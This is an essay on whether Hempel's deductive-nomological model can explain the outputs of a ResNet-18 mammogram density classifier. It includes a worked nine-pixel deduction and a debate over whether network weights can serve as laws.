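# Deductive-nomological explanation of neural network outputs: a mammogram classifier as the case

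## Explanation by laws, and a network that grades breast density

A deductive-nomological (DN) explanation accounts for an event by deducing a statement of the event from premises that include at least one law (*nomos* in Greek). Philosophers of science developed the idea in the 1940s with physics in mind. For example, a planet's position on a given night follows from the laws of motion and gravitation together with its position and speed on an earlier night. More recently, the idea has entered a debate about artificial neural networks, which are computer programs that turn an input, such as an X-ray image, into an output, such as a medical grade, through a very long series of simple arithmetical steps.

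Critics often call such networks black boxes, a name that is misleading in one sense because anyone with the file can read every number in it. With those numbers (the network's weights) and the image, a patient person could calculate the output on paper. It is less clear whether that calculation would explain the output or only reproduce it. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argued in *What is Interpretability?* that the DN model fits networks as it fits any other phenomenon that science explains. Their example was a network that grades the density of breast tissue on mammograms, the X-ray images doctors use to screen for breast cancer.

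Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo (2024), in *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens*, trace the distinction between knowing that something is so and knowing why to Aristotle (XAI stands for explainable AI). Early medical programs gave this distinction little urgency. MYCIN, which helped doctors choose antimicrobial drugs, applied explicit rules of inference, and a doctor could ask it for the reasoning behind its advice. But a neural network learns its weights from data, and a doctor can't read them as a list of reasons.

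### The schema of 1948

Some earlier philosophers of science thought poorly of explanation. According to Mattioli and colleagues, Ernst Mach and Pierre Duhem wanted to judge a physical theory by how well it describes, not by how much it explains. *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) made explanation central to the philosophy of science again by giving it a logical form.

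An explanation in their sense has two parts. The explanandum is the sentence that describes the event (the sentence, not the event itself). The explanans is the set of sentences that account for it, and it contains both general laws, $L_1, \dots, L_n$, and statements of the particular conditions that held beforehand, $C_1, \dots, C_m$. With $E$ for the explanandum, the schema is

$$L_1, \dots, L_n,\; C_1, \dots, C_m \;\therefore\; E$$

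where the three dots mean "therefore". The same form covers the explanation of one law by others: Galileo's law of falling bodies follows from Newton's laws. Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions that the argument has to meet.

1. $E$ follows from the explanans by logic alone.
2. The explanans contains at least one general law, and the derivation needs it. Without the laws, $E$ no longer follows.
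3. The explanans has empirical content, so that an experiment or observation could in principle test it.
4. Every sentence in the explanans is true.

Hempel and Oppenheim acknowledged that the third condition adds nothing new. $E$ describes something observable, so premises that entail $E$ have at least one testable consequence. The fourth condition, which philosophers call factivity, rules out false premises even when they have excellent evidence behind them. An argument that rests on a false premise explains nothing, however persuasive people found it at the time.

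Erasmus and colleagues illustrate the model with a steel bearing that moves across a flat table when someone brings a magnet near. They cite one law, that magnetic fields attract all ferrous metals, and one fact, the magnet's approach. Strictly, the conclusion needs a little more than that, because attraction alone does not entail movement. A fuller version runs:

- $L_1$: Magnetic fields attract all ferrous metals.
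- $L_2$: A body at rest starts to move in the direction of a pull that exceeds whatever holds the body back.
- $C_1$: The bearing is steel, which is a ferrous metal.
- $C_2$: Someone brought a magnet close to the bearing.
- $C_3$: Friction on the table was weaker than the magnet's pull.
- $E$: The bearing moved towards the magnet.

Without $L_1$, nothing connects the magnet with the bearing. If the bearing was aluminium, the argument is still valid, but $C_1$ is false, so the argument does not explain the movement. The example does not settle what makes a generalisation a law rather than just a true summary. Later critics also found deductions that satisfy all four conditions and still seem to explain nothing.

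Someone who knew these premises a minute earlier could have used them to predict that the bearing would move. Hempel thought this held generally. He claimed that explanations and predictions have the same structure, and that an explanation is a prediction made after the fact. The reference page *Covering Law Explanation* lists this as the structural identity thesis. When Hempel returned to the thesis in 1965, he defended the claim that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, but left open whether every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation. The second claim is the one that matters for networks, because anyone who computes a network's output from its weights and the image can predict that output. Whether the same computation also explains the output depends on whether the second claim is true and, since the schema requires a law, on whether the computation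 uses one.

### How a convolutional network turns an image into a class

A computer stores a digital mammogram as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. A convolutional neural network processes the grid with filters. A filter is a much smaller grid of weights, often three by three, which the program slides across the image. At each position it multiplies every weight by the pixel value underneath, adds up the products, and adds one further number, the bias. For a filter with weights $w_{uv}$ and bias $b$, the result at position $(i,j)$ of an image $x$ is

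$$z_{ij} = b + \sum_{u,v} w_{uv}\, x_{i+u,\,j+v}.$$

Suppose a filter has −1, 0, 1 in each of its three rows and a bias of −50. On a patch whose rows are all 10, 10, 200 (dark on the left, bright on the right), each row contributes 190, so the sum is 570 and adding the bias gives 520. On a patch of uniform brightness, each row contributes zero and the result is −50. The network then applies ReLU (rectified linear unit), a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so the filter's output is 520 at the edge and 0 on the uniform patch. This filter detects edges of one orientation, but in a real network training sets the weights, and many filters can't be described so simply.

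A layer holds many filters, each of which produces its own grid, and the filters of the next layer slide over all of those grids together. Pooling, applied between some layers, shrinks a grid by replacing each small patch of values with its largest value or its average. ResNet networks also have residual connections, which add the input of a block of layers to its result, so a block that receives numbers $x$ and computes $F(x)$ passes on $x + F(x)$. Designers introduced these connections because very deep networks are hard to train without them. ResNet-18, the network used here, has 17 convolutional layers and a last layer of a different kind, with rescaling steps in between.

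The last layer is fully connected, which means that each of its results depends on all the numbers it receives. It computes one number per class, the class score:

$$s_k = b_k + \sum_j w_{kj}\, h_j,$$

where the $h_j$ are the numbers that reach the layer and $k$ stands for a class. The class with the largest score is the output. If the scores for four density classes came out as 0.3, 1.1, 2.6 and 0.9, the output would be the third class. Many programs convert the scores into values between 0 and 1 that add up to 1 and treat these as probabilities, but the conversion preserves the order, so the largest score and the highest probability always belong to the same class.

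During training, a program runs the network on images that people have already graded, measures how far the scores are from the right answers, and changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many repetitions, training stops and the weights stay fixed. The architecture and trained weights together determine one function from images to class scores, the network function. This function gives image $I$ a score $f_k(I)$ for each class $k$, and the output is the class $c$ for which $f_c(I)$ is largest.

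### The breast-density network

Dense breasts contain much glandular and fibrous tissue relative to fat. This tissue appears white on a mammogram and can hide a tumour, and density is itself a risk factor for cancer. Radiologists in the United States grade density by eye on the four-category scale of the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System, or BI-RADS. *Enhancing Accuracy in Breast Density Assessment Using Deep Learning* describes the four categories as almost entirely fatty breasts, breasts with scattered areas of dense tissue, heterogeneously dense breasts, in which small masses may not be visible, and extremely dense breasts. For many purposes, only the distinction between the lower two categories (non-dense) and the upper two (dense) matters.

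Grading by eye varies a great deal from reader to reader. In a National Cancer Institute study of 30 radiology facilities, cited in *Mammographic Breast Density Model Using Semi-Supervised Learning Reduces Inter-/Intra-Reader Variability*, individual readers put between 6.3% and 84.5% of mammograms in the dense half, with an average of 36.9%. Hoping to reduce this inconsistency, Lehman, Yala and colleagues (2019), a group from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Massachusetts General Hospital, trained a network on 41,479 mammograms from 27,684 women, taken between January 2009 and May 2011. In *Mammographic Breast Density Assessment Using Deep Learning*, they describe using the original radiologist's grade as the right answer and testing the network on 8,677 mammograms from 5,741 other women. In a review, *Artificial intelligence in mammographic phenotyping of breast cancer risk*,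 Gastounioti, Desai and colleagues (2022) identify the architecture as ResNet-18 and put the whole dataset at 58,894 images from 39,272 women. The 8,738 images in neither the training set nor the test set presumably served as a validation set, which developers use to choose settings during training.

Erasmus and colleagues give the size of the test set as 8,977, which looks like a slip for 8,677. Their four figures for agreement between the network and radiologists are correct. Three come from MIT News' *Automated system identifies dense tissue, a risk factor for breast cancer*, the university's own account of the work. The abstract of Lehman and colleagues' Radiology paper gives the fourth, 94%, and otherwise reports agreement as kappa.

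| Setting | Mammograms | Did readers see the network's grade? | Agreement on four categories | Agreement on dense or non-dense | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 8,677 | No | 77% | 87% | 0.67 |
| Consensus of five radiologists | 500 | No | – | – | 0.78 |
| Clinic | 10,763 | Yes | 90% | 94% | 0.85 |

Kappa measures agreement between readers after correcting for chance. If two readers each called 40% of mammograms dense at random, they would still agree on 52% of them. Kappa is $(p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the weighted version used in the table, a disagreement of two categories counts twice as much as a disagreement of one. Gastounioti and colleagues put kappa among human readers between 0.4 and 0.7, so the network's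 test result of 0.67 is near the top of the human range.

The clinic figures call for more caution because the radiologists saw the network's grade before giving their own judgment. Each scan opened with that grade on the screen, and the radiologist accepted or rejected it. In the test set, radiologists had graded the images years before the network existed, and the five readers in the consensus study worked without knowing the network's grade, the original grade or one another's. The 94% is the share of the network's dense or non-dense grades that radiologists accepted in the clinic, 10,149 of 10,763. Many breasts lie close to a boundary between categories, where either grade is defensible, and a reader in doubt has little reason to overrule the grade on display. The kappas are consistent with readers deferring to the network in this way. The rise from 0.67 to 0.78 is expected, because a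 consensus of five should be steadier than any single reader. But kappa rose further, to 0.85, in the clinic, where the readings came from eight radiologists who were not working in consensus.

Evidence from later use supports the same conclusion. *Impact of a Deep Learning Model for Predicting Mammographic Breast Density* (Dontchos, Cavallo-Hom and colleagues, 2022) compared 85,124 screening mammograms from 2017 and 2019 at three sites, two of which had adopted the network in 2018. The odds that a radiologist graded a mammogram as dense fell at both of those sites, to 0.93 times their earlier value at the academic practice (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 0.99) and 0.81 times at the community practice (0.70 to 0.93). At the third site, which never had the network, the odds rose to 1.13 times their earlier value (1.01 to 1.27). If the network had only matched the grades radiologists would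 have given anyway, adopting it should not have changed the odds. The study covered only three sites and did not assign the network to them at random, so other differences between the practices may explain part of the gap. Still, the most likely explanation is that the network's grade influences the grade the radiologist records. To that extent, the clinic figures overstate how often the network would agree with a radiologist who had not seen its grade.

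None of this shows that the influence is harmful. In the Radiological Society of North America's article *Artificial Intelligence Used in Clinical Practice to Measure Breast Density*, Lehman pointed out that the network was not necessarily wrong in the 6% of cases where the radiologist disagreed, because readers vary so much. A network that moves inconsistent readers towards a common standard may do some good.

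By the time of that article, the hospital had been running the network on all its screening mammograms since January 2018. Dontchos and colleagues' data on its use extend into September 2019. Gastounioti and colleagues list the network among the publicly available models, which matters because outsiders need the weights to write a DN explanation. Lehman has since moved on to predicting cancer risk, and founded Clairity in 2020. According to AuntMinnie's *Clairity deploys AI for breast cancer risk prediction*, the US Food and Drug Administration has authorised the company's software, which estimates a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer and is separate from the density network.

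### Output, accuracy and density

US federal law now requires mammography facilities to include breast density in their reports to patients and physicians, according to Health Imaging's *How AI can help ‘see beyond’ breast density*. A woman who learns from such a report that her breasts are dense may well ask why, and she could mean several things.

The patient may be asking why her breasts are dense. They are dense because of the amount of glandular and fibrous tissue in them, and a fuller explanation would come from biology. The network's weights are not part of that explanation, because her tissue had this composition before any program processed the image.

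The question of why anyone should trust the grade is about the network's accuracy, which is a rate over many images. Erasmus and colleagues explain this rate with another of Hempel's models, inductive-statistical explanation, in which the premises make the conclusion probable without guaranteeing it. Their standard example is a patient with a mutated *BRCA1* gene. The mutation raises the probability of breast cancer and so helps explain why she has it, but nobody can deduce the cancer from the mutation. They suggest that the training procedure and the mammograms in the dataset similarly explain why the network agrees with experts as often as it does. Accuracy here means agreement with radiologists. Measuring density directly would require removing the breast, as Gastounioti and colleagues note, so developers almost always use radiologists' grades as the standard, including any errors they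 contain.

Or she may be asking about the output, that is, why the network put this image in this class. (If a radiologist then accepted the grade, the report also depends on that decision, which needs its own explanation.) A misgraded image shows how this question differs from the other two. Suppose the network puts a fatty breast in the "dense" class. The weights and pixels yield that output as strictly as they would a correct one, so we can still deduce it, even though there is no dense tissue to explain and the case counts against the network's accuracy. Deducing the output is therefore no evidence that the grade is right. Erasmus and colleagues apply the DN model to the output. Their explanandum is the statement that the network put image $I$ in class $c$, whether or not a radiologist would have given that grade.

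## A classification written out as a deduction

For the density network, Erasmus and colleagues give what Hempel called an explanation sketch, an outline that needs filling in to become a complete explanation. To explain why the network put image $I$ in class $c$, they would list the network's architecture, every weight, and the numbers that enter the first layer. They sort these into law-like premises and particular facts.

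The law-like premises are:

- how the weights of all the relevant nodes and edges produced the output value (a node is a place where the network computes one number, and an edge carries that number to another node);
- the rule that the network assigns an input to the most probable class.

The particular facts about $I$ are:

- the input values, that is, the pixels;
- the output value $c$.

Some of this needs correcting before anyone can fill it in. "How the weights produced the output value" describes one event, the processing of $I$, but a general premise has to cover every image. The network function can supply that premise, because it gives every class a score for any image. Erasmus and colleagues also say the network compares its output value with ranges that it learned for the classes during training and testing. A ResNet-18 computes one score per class and picks the largest, which is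 the rule they state in the next sentence. It has no such ranges, and testing doesn't change its weights.

### The output among the premises

The last item on the list is a more serious problem, because it makes $c$, the class that the network chose in the explanandum, a premise as well. Read literally, the argument starts from the statement that the output for $I$ was $c$ and concludes that the network put $I$ in class $c$. This is valid but circular. It also fails a condition that Erasmus and colleagues accept, that the deduction would be invalid without its law. With the output as a premise, the conclusion would still follow if we deleted every weight, every pixel and both law-like premises.

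"Output value" may instead mean something else, such as the scores from the last layer. The argument is then no longer circular, because deriving the class from the scores requires the rule about the most probable class. But the deduction still doesn't need the weights or pixels, since the four scores and that rule are enough to derive the class. The explanation would only be that this class had the highest score, without explaining why its score was the highest.

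Fortunately the argument doesn't need this premise on either reading. The weights and pixels determine the scores, and the scores determine the class, so we can remove the output from the premises and derive it instead. Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, rejects the account for other reasons, but he restates it in this form, with an exact description of the model in the place of the laws, the features of the image as the particular facts, and $c$ only in the conclusion. Using the network function, the repaired argument runs:

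- $L_1$: For every image $x$ and every class $k$, the network gives $k$ the score $f_k(x)$.
- $L_2$: The network puts every image in the class with the largest score.
- $C_1$: Image $I$ consists of the pixel values $p_1, \dots, p_n$.
- $E$: The network put $I$ in class $c$.

A calculation between $C_1$ and $E$ shows that $f_c(I)$ is larger than the other scores. The calculation adds no premise about the world, because its steps are true for any network and image. $L_1$ looks short only because $f_k$ abbreviates the architecture and all the weights. Philosophers dispute whether $L_1$ and $L_2$ are laws, so "candidate law" is the safer name.

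### A network with nine pixels

An invented network, small enough to fit in a table, shows what the full argument looks like. It classifies a three-by-three image, in which each pixel is 1 (white) or 0 (black), as "dense" or "not dense". It has a single two-by-two filter, with all four weights equal to 1 and a bias of −2, followed by ReLU. The filter fits on the image in four positions, or windows, and the network averages the four results. The last layer uses this average, $h$, to compute a score of $2h - 0.4$ for "dense" and $-h + 0.5$ for "not dense".

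The image has a white square in its top right corner. Its rows are (0, 1, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0).

| Line | Statement | Kind | Follows from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Image $I$ has the rows (0, 1, 1), (0, 1, 1), (0, 0, 0). | Particular fact | – |
| 2 | For every image, the value of a window is the sum of its four pixels minus 2, or 0 if that is negative. | Candidate law | – |
| 3 | For every image, $h$ is the average of the four window values. | Candidate law | – |
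| 4 | For every image, the score for "dense" is $2h - 0.4$ and the score for "not dense" is $-h + 0.5$. | Candidate law | – |
| 5 | The network puts every image in the class with the larger score. | Candidate law | – |
| 6 | Top left window: 0 + 1 + 0 + 1 − 2 = 0, so its value is 0. | Arithmetic | 1, 2 |
| 7 | Top right window: 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 2, so its value is 2. | Arithmetic | 1, 2 |
| 8 | Bottom left window: 0 + 1 + 0 + 0 − 2 = −1, so its value is 0. | Arithmetic | 1, 2 |
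| 9 | Bottom right window: 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 − 2 = 0, so its value is 0. | Arithmetic | 1, 2 |
| 10 | $h$ = (0 + 2 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.5. | Arithmetic | 3, 6–9 |
| 11 | Score for "dense": 2(0.5) − 0.4 = 0.6. | Arithmetic | 4, 10 |
| 12 | Score for "not dense": −0.5 + 0.5 = 0. | Arithmetic | 4, 10 |
| 13 | 0.6 is larger than 0. | Arithmetic | 11, 12 |
| 14 | The network put $I$ in the class "dense". | Explanandum | 5, 13 |

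Lines 2 to 4 together are $L_1$, line 5 is $L_2$ and line 1 is $C_1$. The deduction needs all five lines. Without line 4, for instance, nothing connects the average with either class. Anyone can test the premises by running the network, and they are true if the program has these weights. Apart from the doubt about whether lines 2 to 5 are laws, the argument meets all four of Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions.

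If we added the output to the premises, as the original sketch does, line 14 would appear at both the top and the bottom of the table, and we could cross out everything in between.

Writing the argument out also shows that $L_2$ is incomplete. If $h$ were exactly 0.3, both classes would score 0.2 and line 5 would select neither. A real program has some way of breaking ties, and a complete explanans would have to include it, though exact ties must be rare in a network that computes its scores to many decimal places.

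### ResNet-18 on paper

The density network has the same kinds of parts, but far more of them. The count of 18 layers excludes the rescaling steps between convolutions, called batch normalisation (*Lecture Notes*, 2023). These steps also have learned weights, so a full deduction would have to include them.

PyTorch, a software library that many researchers use to build networks, includes a version of ResNet-18. Its reference page, *resnet18*, lists 11,689,512 parameters (weights and biases) and a file size of 44.7 MB. This version sorts colour photographs into 1,000 classes, such as goldfish. A four-class version needs a smaller last layer. That layer receives 512 numbers, so it needs 4 × 512 weights and 4 biases, or 2,052 parameters, instead of the 513,000 needed for 1,000 classes. A four-class ResNet-18 therefore has 11,178,564 parameters.

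OpenVINO's *resnet-18-pytorch*, a page about the same network in another software toolkit, gives the input as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each. That makes 50,176 pixels and 150,528 numbers.

The number of multiplications is much larger than either figure. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), which introduced ResNets, reports 1.8 billion multiply-adds for one image, each consisting of one multiplication and the addition of its result to a running total. PyTorch gives 1.81 billion. OpenVINO gives 3.637 billion operations, about twice as many, presumably because it counts the multiplication and the addition separately.

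Eleven million weights can take part in 1.8 billion multiplications because a filter uses the same weights at every position. According to *Performance Analysis of Deep Learning Workloads on Leading-edge Systems* (2019), the number of operations per parameter in a convolutional layer, for a single image, equals the number of positions in the grid that the layer produces. The nine-pixel network has four positions, so each of its four filter weights takes part in four multiplications. The first layer of ResNet-18 has 64 filters, each with seven by seven weights for each of three colours, which makes 9,408 weights. It produces grids of 112 by 112, so each weight takes part in 12,544 multiplications, and the layer performs about 118 million. The last convolutional layers produce grids of seven by seven, so each weight there takes part in only 49.

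| Quantity | Nine-pixel network | Standard ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the input | 9 | 150,528 |
| Parameters | 9 | 11,689,512 |
| Multiplications per image | 18 | about 1.81 billion |

The length of the written deduction can be estimated from the counts for the standard version. The premises contain 11,840,040 numbers (the parameters plus the input). With one number per line and 50 lines per page, they would fill about 237,000 pages. The calculation, with one multiply-add per line, would take another 36 million pages. A person who checked one line of the calculation every second, day and night, would finish in about 57 years. The density network takes "less than a second per image", according to Adam Yala, one of its developers, quoted by MIT News.

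A different layout changes the page count but not the amount of arithmetic. Lines 6 to 9 of the table each compute a whole window. In that format, the convolutional layers of ResNet-18 would take only about 2.3 million lines, based on the layer sizes that He and colleagues list, but each line for the last few layers would add up 4,608 products. The estimate also depends on image size. Doubling an image's height and width gives the filters four times as many positions and requires roughly four times as many multiplications. If the density network takes larger images than the standard version does, its deduction is longer than these figures suggest.

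### What the deduction provides and what it omits

Besides predicting a grade, the deduction can be used to check the program. If the derivation ends in "scattered" and the hospital's screen shows "heterogeneous", either the calculation contains a mistake or a premise is false. For example, the hospital may have installed different weights, or its software may crop the image before the network receives it. An auditor could find the fault by comparing the written results with the program's, layer by layer, allowing for the computer's rounding.

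Páez denies that anyone can check the premises. He argues that there is no direct access to the hidden layers, which lie between the input and the output, and that many different settings of the weights can predict about equally well, so nobody can establish which of them produced a given output. This would be a problem for someone who had to infer the weights from the training data or the network's behaviour, but a developer can read them from the file and have the program print the results of every hidden layer for any image. Outsiders can do the same with a public model such as the density network. Páez's objection is stronger for a commercial product whose maker keeps the weights secret. The deduction still exists, but a hospital or a patient can't confirm that its premises are true.

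Even a deduction with true premises does not identify which pixels mattered. In the table, all nine pixels are simply numbers to add up. But if any one of the four white pixels turns black, the value of the top right window falls from 2 to 1 and the average to 0.25. The scores become 0.1 for "dense" and 0.25 for "not dense", so the output changes. The five black pixels could take any values between 0 and 1 without changing the output. The table doesn't show these differences, and finding them requires further calculations about images other than $I$.

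Páez gives a reason why such facts are hard to read off the weights. In a linear system, each input contributes separately to the result. ReLU makes a network nonlinear, so the effect of one input can depend on the others. For example, if only the bottom left pixel of the small image turns white, no score changes, because the sum in its window only rises from −1 to 0. If the pixel above it is already white, the same change adds 0.5 to the score for "dense", so no single number describes how much the bottom left pixel matters, even in a network with nine parameters.

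The deduction also takes the weights as given. With a filter bias of −3 instead of −2, the nine-pixel network would have put the same image in "not dense". Line 2 includes the bias but doesn't explain its value, which someone made up for the example. The density network's weights came from training, and deducing their values would require many more premises, including all the training mammograms, radiologists' grades for them, the weights' starting values and the procedure for changing them. A patient who asks why the network treats a certain texture as dense may well be asking about this training, which the deduction of her result leaves out.

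Erasmus and colleagues grant that some deductions are too long to hold in mind, but they maintain that complexity never makes a phenomenon less explainable. They compare such cases with Georges Gonthier's proof that four colours are enough for any map, which relies on a computer for many of its steps. They propose keeping the premises and the conclusion and looking for a shorter deduction from one to the other. They count this as a kind of interpretation, by which they mean turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand.

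There is a shorter deduction for the nine-pixel network. The top right window has the value 2, and ReLU prevents any window value from being negative. So the average is at least 0.5, the score for "dense" is at least 0.6, and the score for "not dense" is at most 0, which means the output must be "dense". This deduction skips the sums for the other three windows and shows that the white square was enough to produce that output. ResNet-18 may also have shorter deductions for some images, but they are much harder to find among billions of steps.

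### A law that fits on one line

Erasmus and colleagues give a second example, whose explanation is short from the start. They imagine a network that has learned to output the absolute value of its input, the number without any minus sign. The "law" (their quotation marks) is $h(x) = |x|$, where $h$ now stands for the network's whole function. This law and the fact that the input was −1 together entail that the output was 1.

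They don't describe the inside of this network, but it could be very simple. One node computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, another computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, and the last layer adds the two results:

$$h(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = |x|.$$

For an input of −1, the first node gives 0, the second gives 1, and the sum is 1. We can deduce this output from the weights, as in the table, or from the one-line statement $h(x) = |x|$. Both deductions are valid, but the one-line statement also applies to networks with different weights that compute the same function, such as one that doubles the input in its first layer and halves the results in its last.

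Erasmus and colleagues use the example to show how an explanation can become simpler when it covers fewer cases. For positive inputs alone, $h(x) = x$ is enough, without the absolute value. They call the new explanation local relative to the old one because it explains a subset of the outputs the old one explains. The premise has to include the restriction to positive inputs. Without it, the premise gives −1 for an input of −1 and so fails the factivity condition.

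The example itself may not meet the same condition, because training rarely produces round numbers. If training left the weight in the second node at −0.998, the network would output 0.998 for an input of −1. The statement $h(x) = |x|$ would be a good approximation but false, so only the longer statement with the actual weights could serve as a premise. Erasmus and colleagues avoid the problem by stipulating that the network has learned the function.

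Still, the example counts against one of Páez's claims. He describes how nonlinear steps entangle a network's inputs and concludes that no single law-like statement can express the relation between inputs and output. The absolute-value network contains nonlinear steps, yet one short statement expresses this relation completely, so nonlinearity alone doesn't rule out such a statement. Whether a short statement exists depends on the function the network has learned, and most functions with millions of parameters probably have none.

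Erasmus and colleagues offer no counterpart to $h(x) = |x|$ for the density network. They concede that a general account of what makes the network classify tissue as dense might be too complex to understand. Unless someone finds a shorter exact description of the network, $L_1$ has to contain all eleven million parameters.

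## Whether a network's weights can serve as laws

$L_1$, the premise that gives every image its class scores, does better than its critics suggest on the tests philosophers use to tell laws from other true statements. It contains eleven million numbers, so it looks unlike any textbook law, but those tests don't depend on length.

### Tests for a law

The DN model depends on some such test, because even a valid argument isn't a DN explanation unless its premises include a law. Wesley Salmon's history of the subject, *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, describes characterising law-sentences as one of the model's most vexing problems, and philosophers still haven't agreed on a definition of them.

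Hempel and Oppenheim required a law to be true. In the 1770s the astronomer Johann Bode put forward a formula that fitted the known planets' distances from the Sun, but it did not fit Neptune, discovered later. On their view the formula had never been a law, although the early evidence made it reasonable to think it was. They borrowed the word "lawlike" from the philosopher Nelson Goodman for a sentence that has every feature of a law except perhaps truth.

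A lawlike sentence has a general form, as in "all metals conduct electricity", but not every general sentence is lawlike. If a basket contains a few red apples and nothing else, the sentence "every apple in this basket is red" is general and true, but it doesn't explain why any one of the apples is red. Hempel and Oppenheim considered two possible reasons: the sentence covers a finite number of objects, and it refers to a particular thing, the basket.

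Limited scope alone doesn't disqualify a sentence as a law, because Kepler's laws cover only a few planets. Hempel and Oppenheim were even prepared to accept as a law the sentence that all sixteen ice cubes in one refrigerator are colder than 10 °C. Kepler's laws and the ice-cube sentence follow from more comprehensive laws of unlimited scope, and the apple sentence doesn't. Hempel and Oppenheim therefore divided laws into fundamental laws, which make no essential reference to a particular object, and derivative laws, which may do so because fundamental laws entail them. Galileo's law of falling bodies refers to the Earth, so it can only be derivative.

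Another common test, which owes much to Goodman, is whether a generalization supports counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened if things had been different. Because all metals conduct electricity, we can say that a wooden spoon would have conducted if it had been copper. But even if every apple in the basket is red, we can't say that a green apple would have been red if someone had put it there.

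Hempel returned to the scope of laws in 1965, in a passage that Páez uses against Erasmus and colleagues. Hempel wrote that a statement equivalent to a finite list of statements about single cases is not a law, because laws are not just "conveniently telescoped summaries of finite sets of data".

Six kinds of statement might supply the law in the deduction of a density grade.

| Candidate | Example | Particular thing it refers to | Does it settle the grade of one image? |
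|---|---|---|---|
| Network function | This network gives every image $x$ the scores $f_k(x)$. | This network | Yes, with the pixels and the largest-score rule |
| Largest-score rule | This network puts every image in the class with the largest score. | This network | Only with the scores |
| Arithmetic | For all numbers $a$ and $b$, $a + b = b + a$. | None | No |
| Physics of the hardware | The laws that govern currents in a chip | None | In principle, with a full description of the chip |
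| Image features | This network puts every image with a certain pattern in "dense". | This network | Yes, for images with the pattern |
| Regularities of training | Larger networks make fewer errors on average. | Sometimes a dataset | No |

### The network function

Páez holds that a trained model contains nothing general. In his view, a description of the model is a conjunction of singular sentences about its weights and biases, which is what Hempel ruled out.

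This is a fair description of the file that holds the weights. "The first weight is 0.02, the second is −0.11" and so on is a list of eleven million singular statements. But $L_1$ concerns every image, and the list alone does not entail it. To get from the weights to the scores we also need to know what the program does with weights, which is a general matter. Separating the two gives:

- $L_0$: For all weights $w$ and every image $x$, a program that runs the ResNet-18 architecture with weights $w$ gives each class $k$ the score $F_k(w, x)$.
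- $C_2$: The weights in this program are $w^*$.

Here $F$ is the arithmetic of the architecture with the weights left unspecified, so $f_k(x)$ is short for $F_k(w^*, x)$. Together, $L_0$ and $C_2$ entail $L_1$. In this deduction the weights are particular facts rather than laws, as the Sun's mass is in a deduction of a planet's position. Erasmus and colleagues put the weights among the law-like premises. Páez's objection is a good reason not to do that, but it is no reason to reject $L_0$, which mentions no individual network and covers every ResNet-18 that anyone has trained or will train.

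Hempel's warning about finite lists does not apply to $L_1$, even if the network has finitely many possible inputs. If its pixels are all black or white, the nine-pixel network has only $2^9 = 512$ possible inputs, so a table with 512 rows could replace its general premises. If each of the 150,528 numbers in an input to the standard ResNet-18 can take 256 values, the number of possible images is finite too, though it has more than 362,000 digits. Each row of such a table is still a general statement rather than a singular one, because it covers every occasion on which somebody runs the network on that image, including occasions that never arise. By contrast, a log of the grades that the density network gave to the 10,763 mammograms in the clinic would be a summary in Hempel's sense, much like the sentence about the apples.

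Unlike $L_1$, the log also fails the counterfactual test. We can work out from $L_1$ what the grade would have been if some of the pixels had been darker. The log contains that grade only if someone happened to run the darker image. Räz (2024) observes in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* that complete information about a network's inputs and outputs entails the answer to every specific question of this kind.

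Earlier in his chapter, Páez himself writes that a model is "akin to a law of nature" because it admits infinitely many pairs of input and output. He uses this to argue that the DN model, which explains single events, can't explain a whole network. But if a trained network is too much like a law for the DN model to explain, it is odd to deny that there is anything general in it.

The remaining difficulty is that $L_1$ refers to a particular object, one network, but Galileo's law also refers to one planet. Newton's laws give the acceleration of a falling body near a planet's surface as $GM/R^2$, where $G$ is the gravitational constant, $M$ the planet's mass and $R$ its radius. This is about 9.8 metres per second squared for the Earth and 3.7 for Mars. Galileo's law therefore follows from Newton's laws only when combined with facts about one planet, just as $L_1$ follows from $L_0$ only when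 combined with facts about one file. Hempel and Oppenheim defined derivative laws as consequences of fundamental laws alone, which, read strictly, excludes both Galileo's law and $L_1$. Anyone who relaxes the definition to admit Galileo's law has little reason to exclude $L_1$, provided that $L_0$ is a law or follows from laws, which is harder to settle.

Páez also withholds the name "law" because a trained network is custom-made for one purpose, and the features it responds to need not be natural kinds, which are classes like electric charge that play a part in science at large. He thinks AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is probably an exception. But $L_1$ relates pixel values to scores, both of which are definite quantities, and doesn't mention these features.

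Manufacture does not seem decisive either. A factory may make a spring that stretches two centimetres for every newton of force. This relation between force and stretch follows from general facts about steel and the spring's dimensions, and an engineer can rely on it for predictions and counterfactuals. Many people would call it a fact about the spring rather than a law, and may say the same of $L_1$. The deduction would then need $L_0$ as its law, with $L_1$ as an intermediate step.

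### Different weights, similar outputs

Páez's argument that nobody can verify the weights relies on the statistical concept of identifiability. By the textbook definition he quotes, a model is identifiable if a large enough training set would rule out all but one setting of its parameters. Neural networks usually aren't identifiable, so he concludes that a deduction from the weights fails the factivity condition.

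Some settings are fully equivalent because they compute the same function. In the network that outputs absolute values, the two nodes could swap places without changing any output. The first layer of ResNet-18 has 64 filters, which a programmer could arrange in about $10^{89}$ orders without affecting any score (rounding aside), as long as she rearranged the weights in later layers to match. These rearrangements don't affect $L_1$, because a statement about the function is true under all of them or none of them.

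Other settings of the weights have only similar accuracy, and the choice between them matters because they can grade the same image differently. Suppose two networks each agree with radiologists on 77% of test images. Each differs from the radiologists on 23%, so the two could differ from each other on as many as 46%. We couldn't tell from accuracy alone which one graded a particular mammogram. But someone who has the file of weights can compare its checksum (a short code that almost certainly changes if any weight does) with that of the developer's original.

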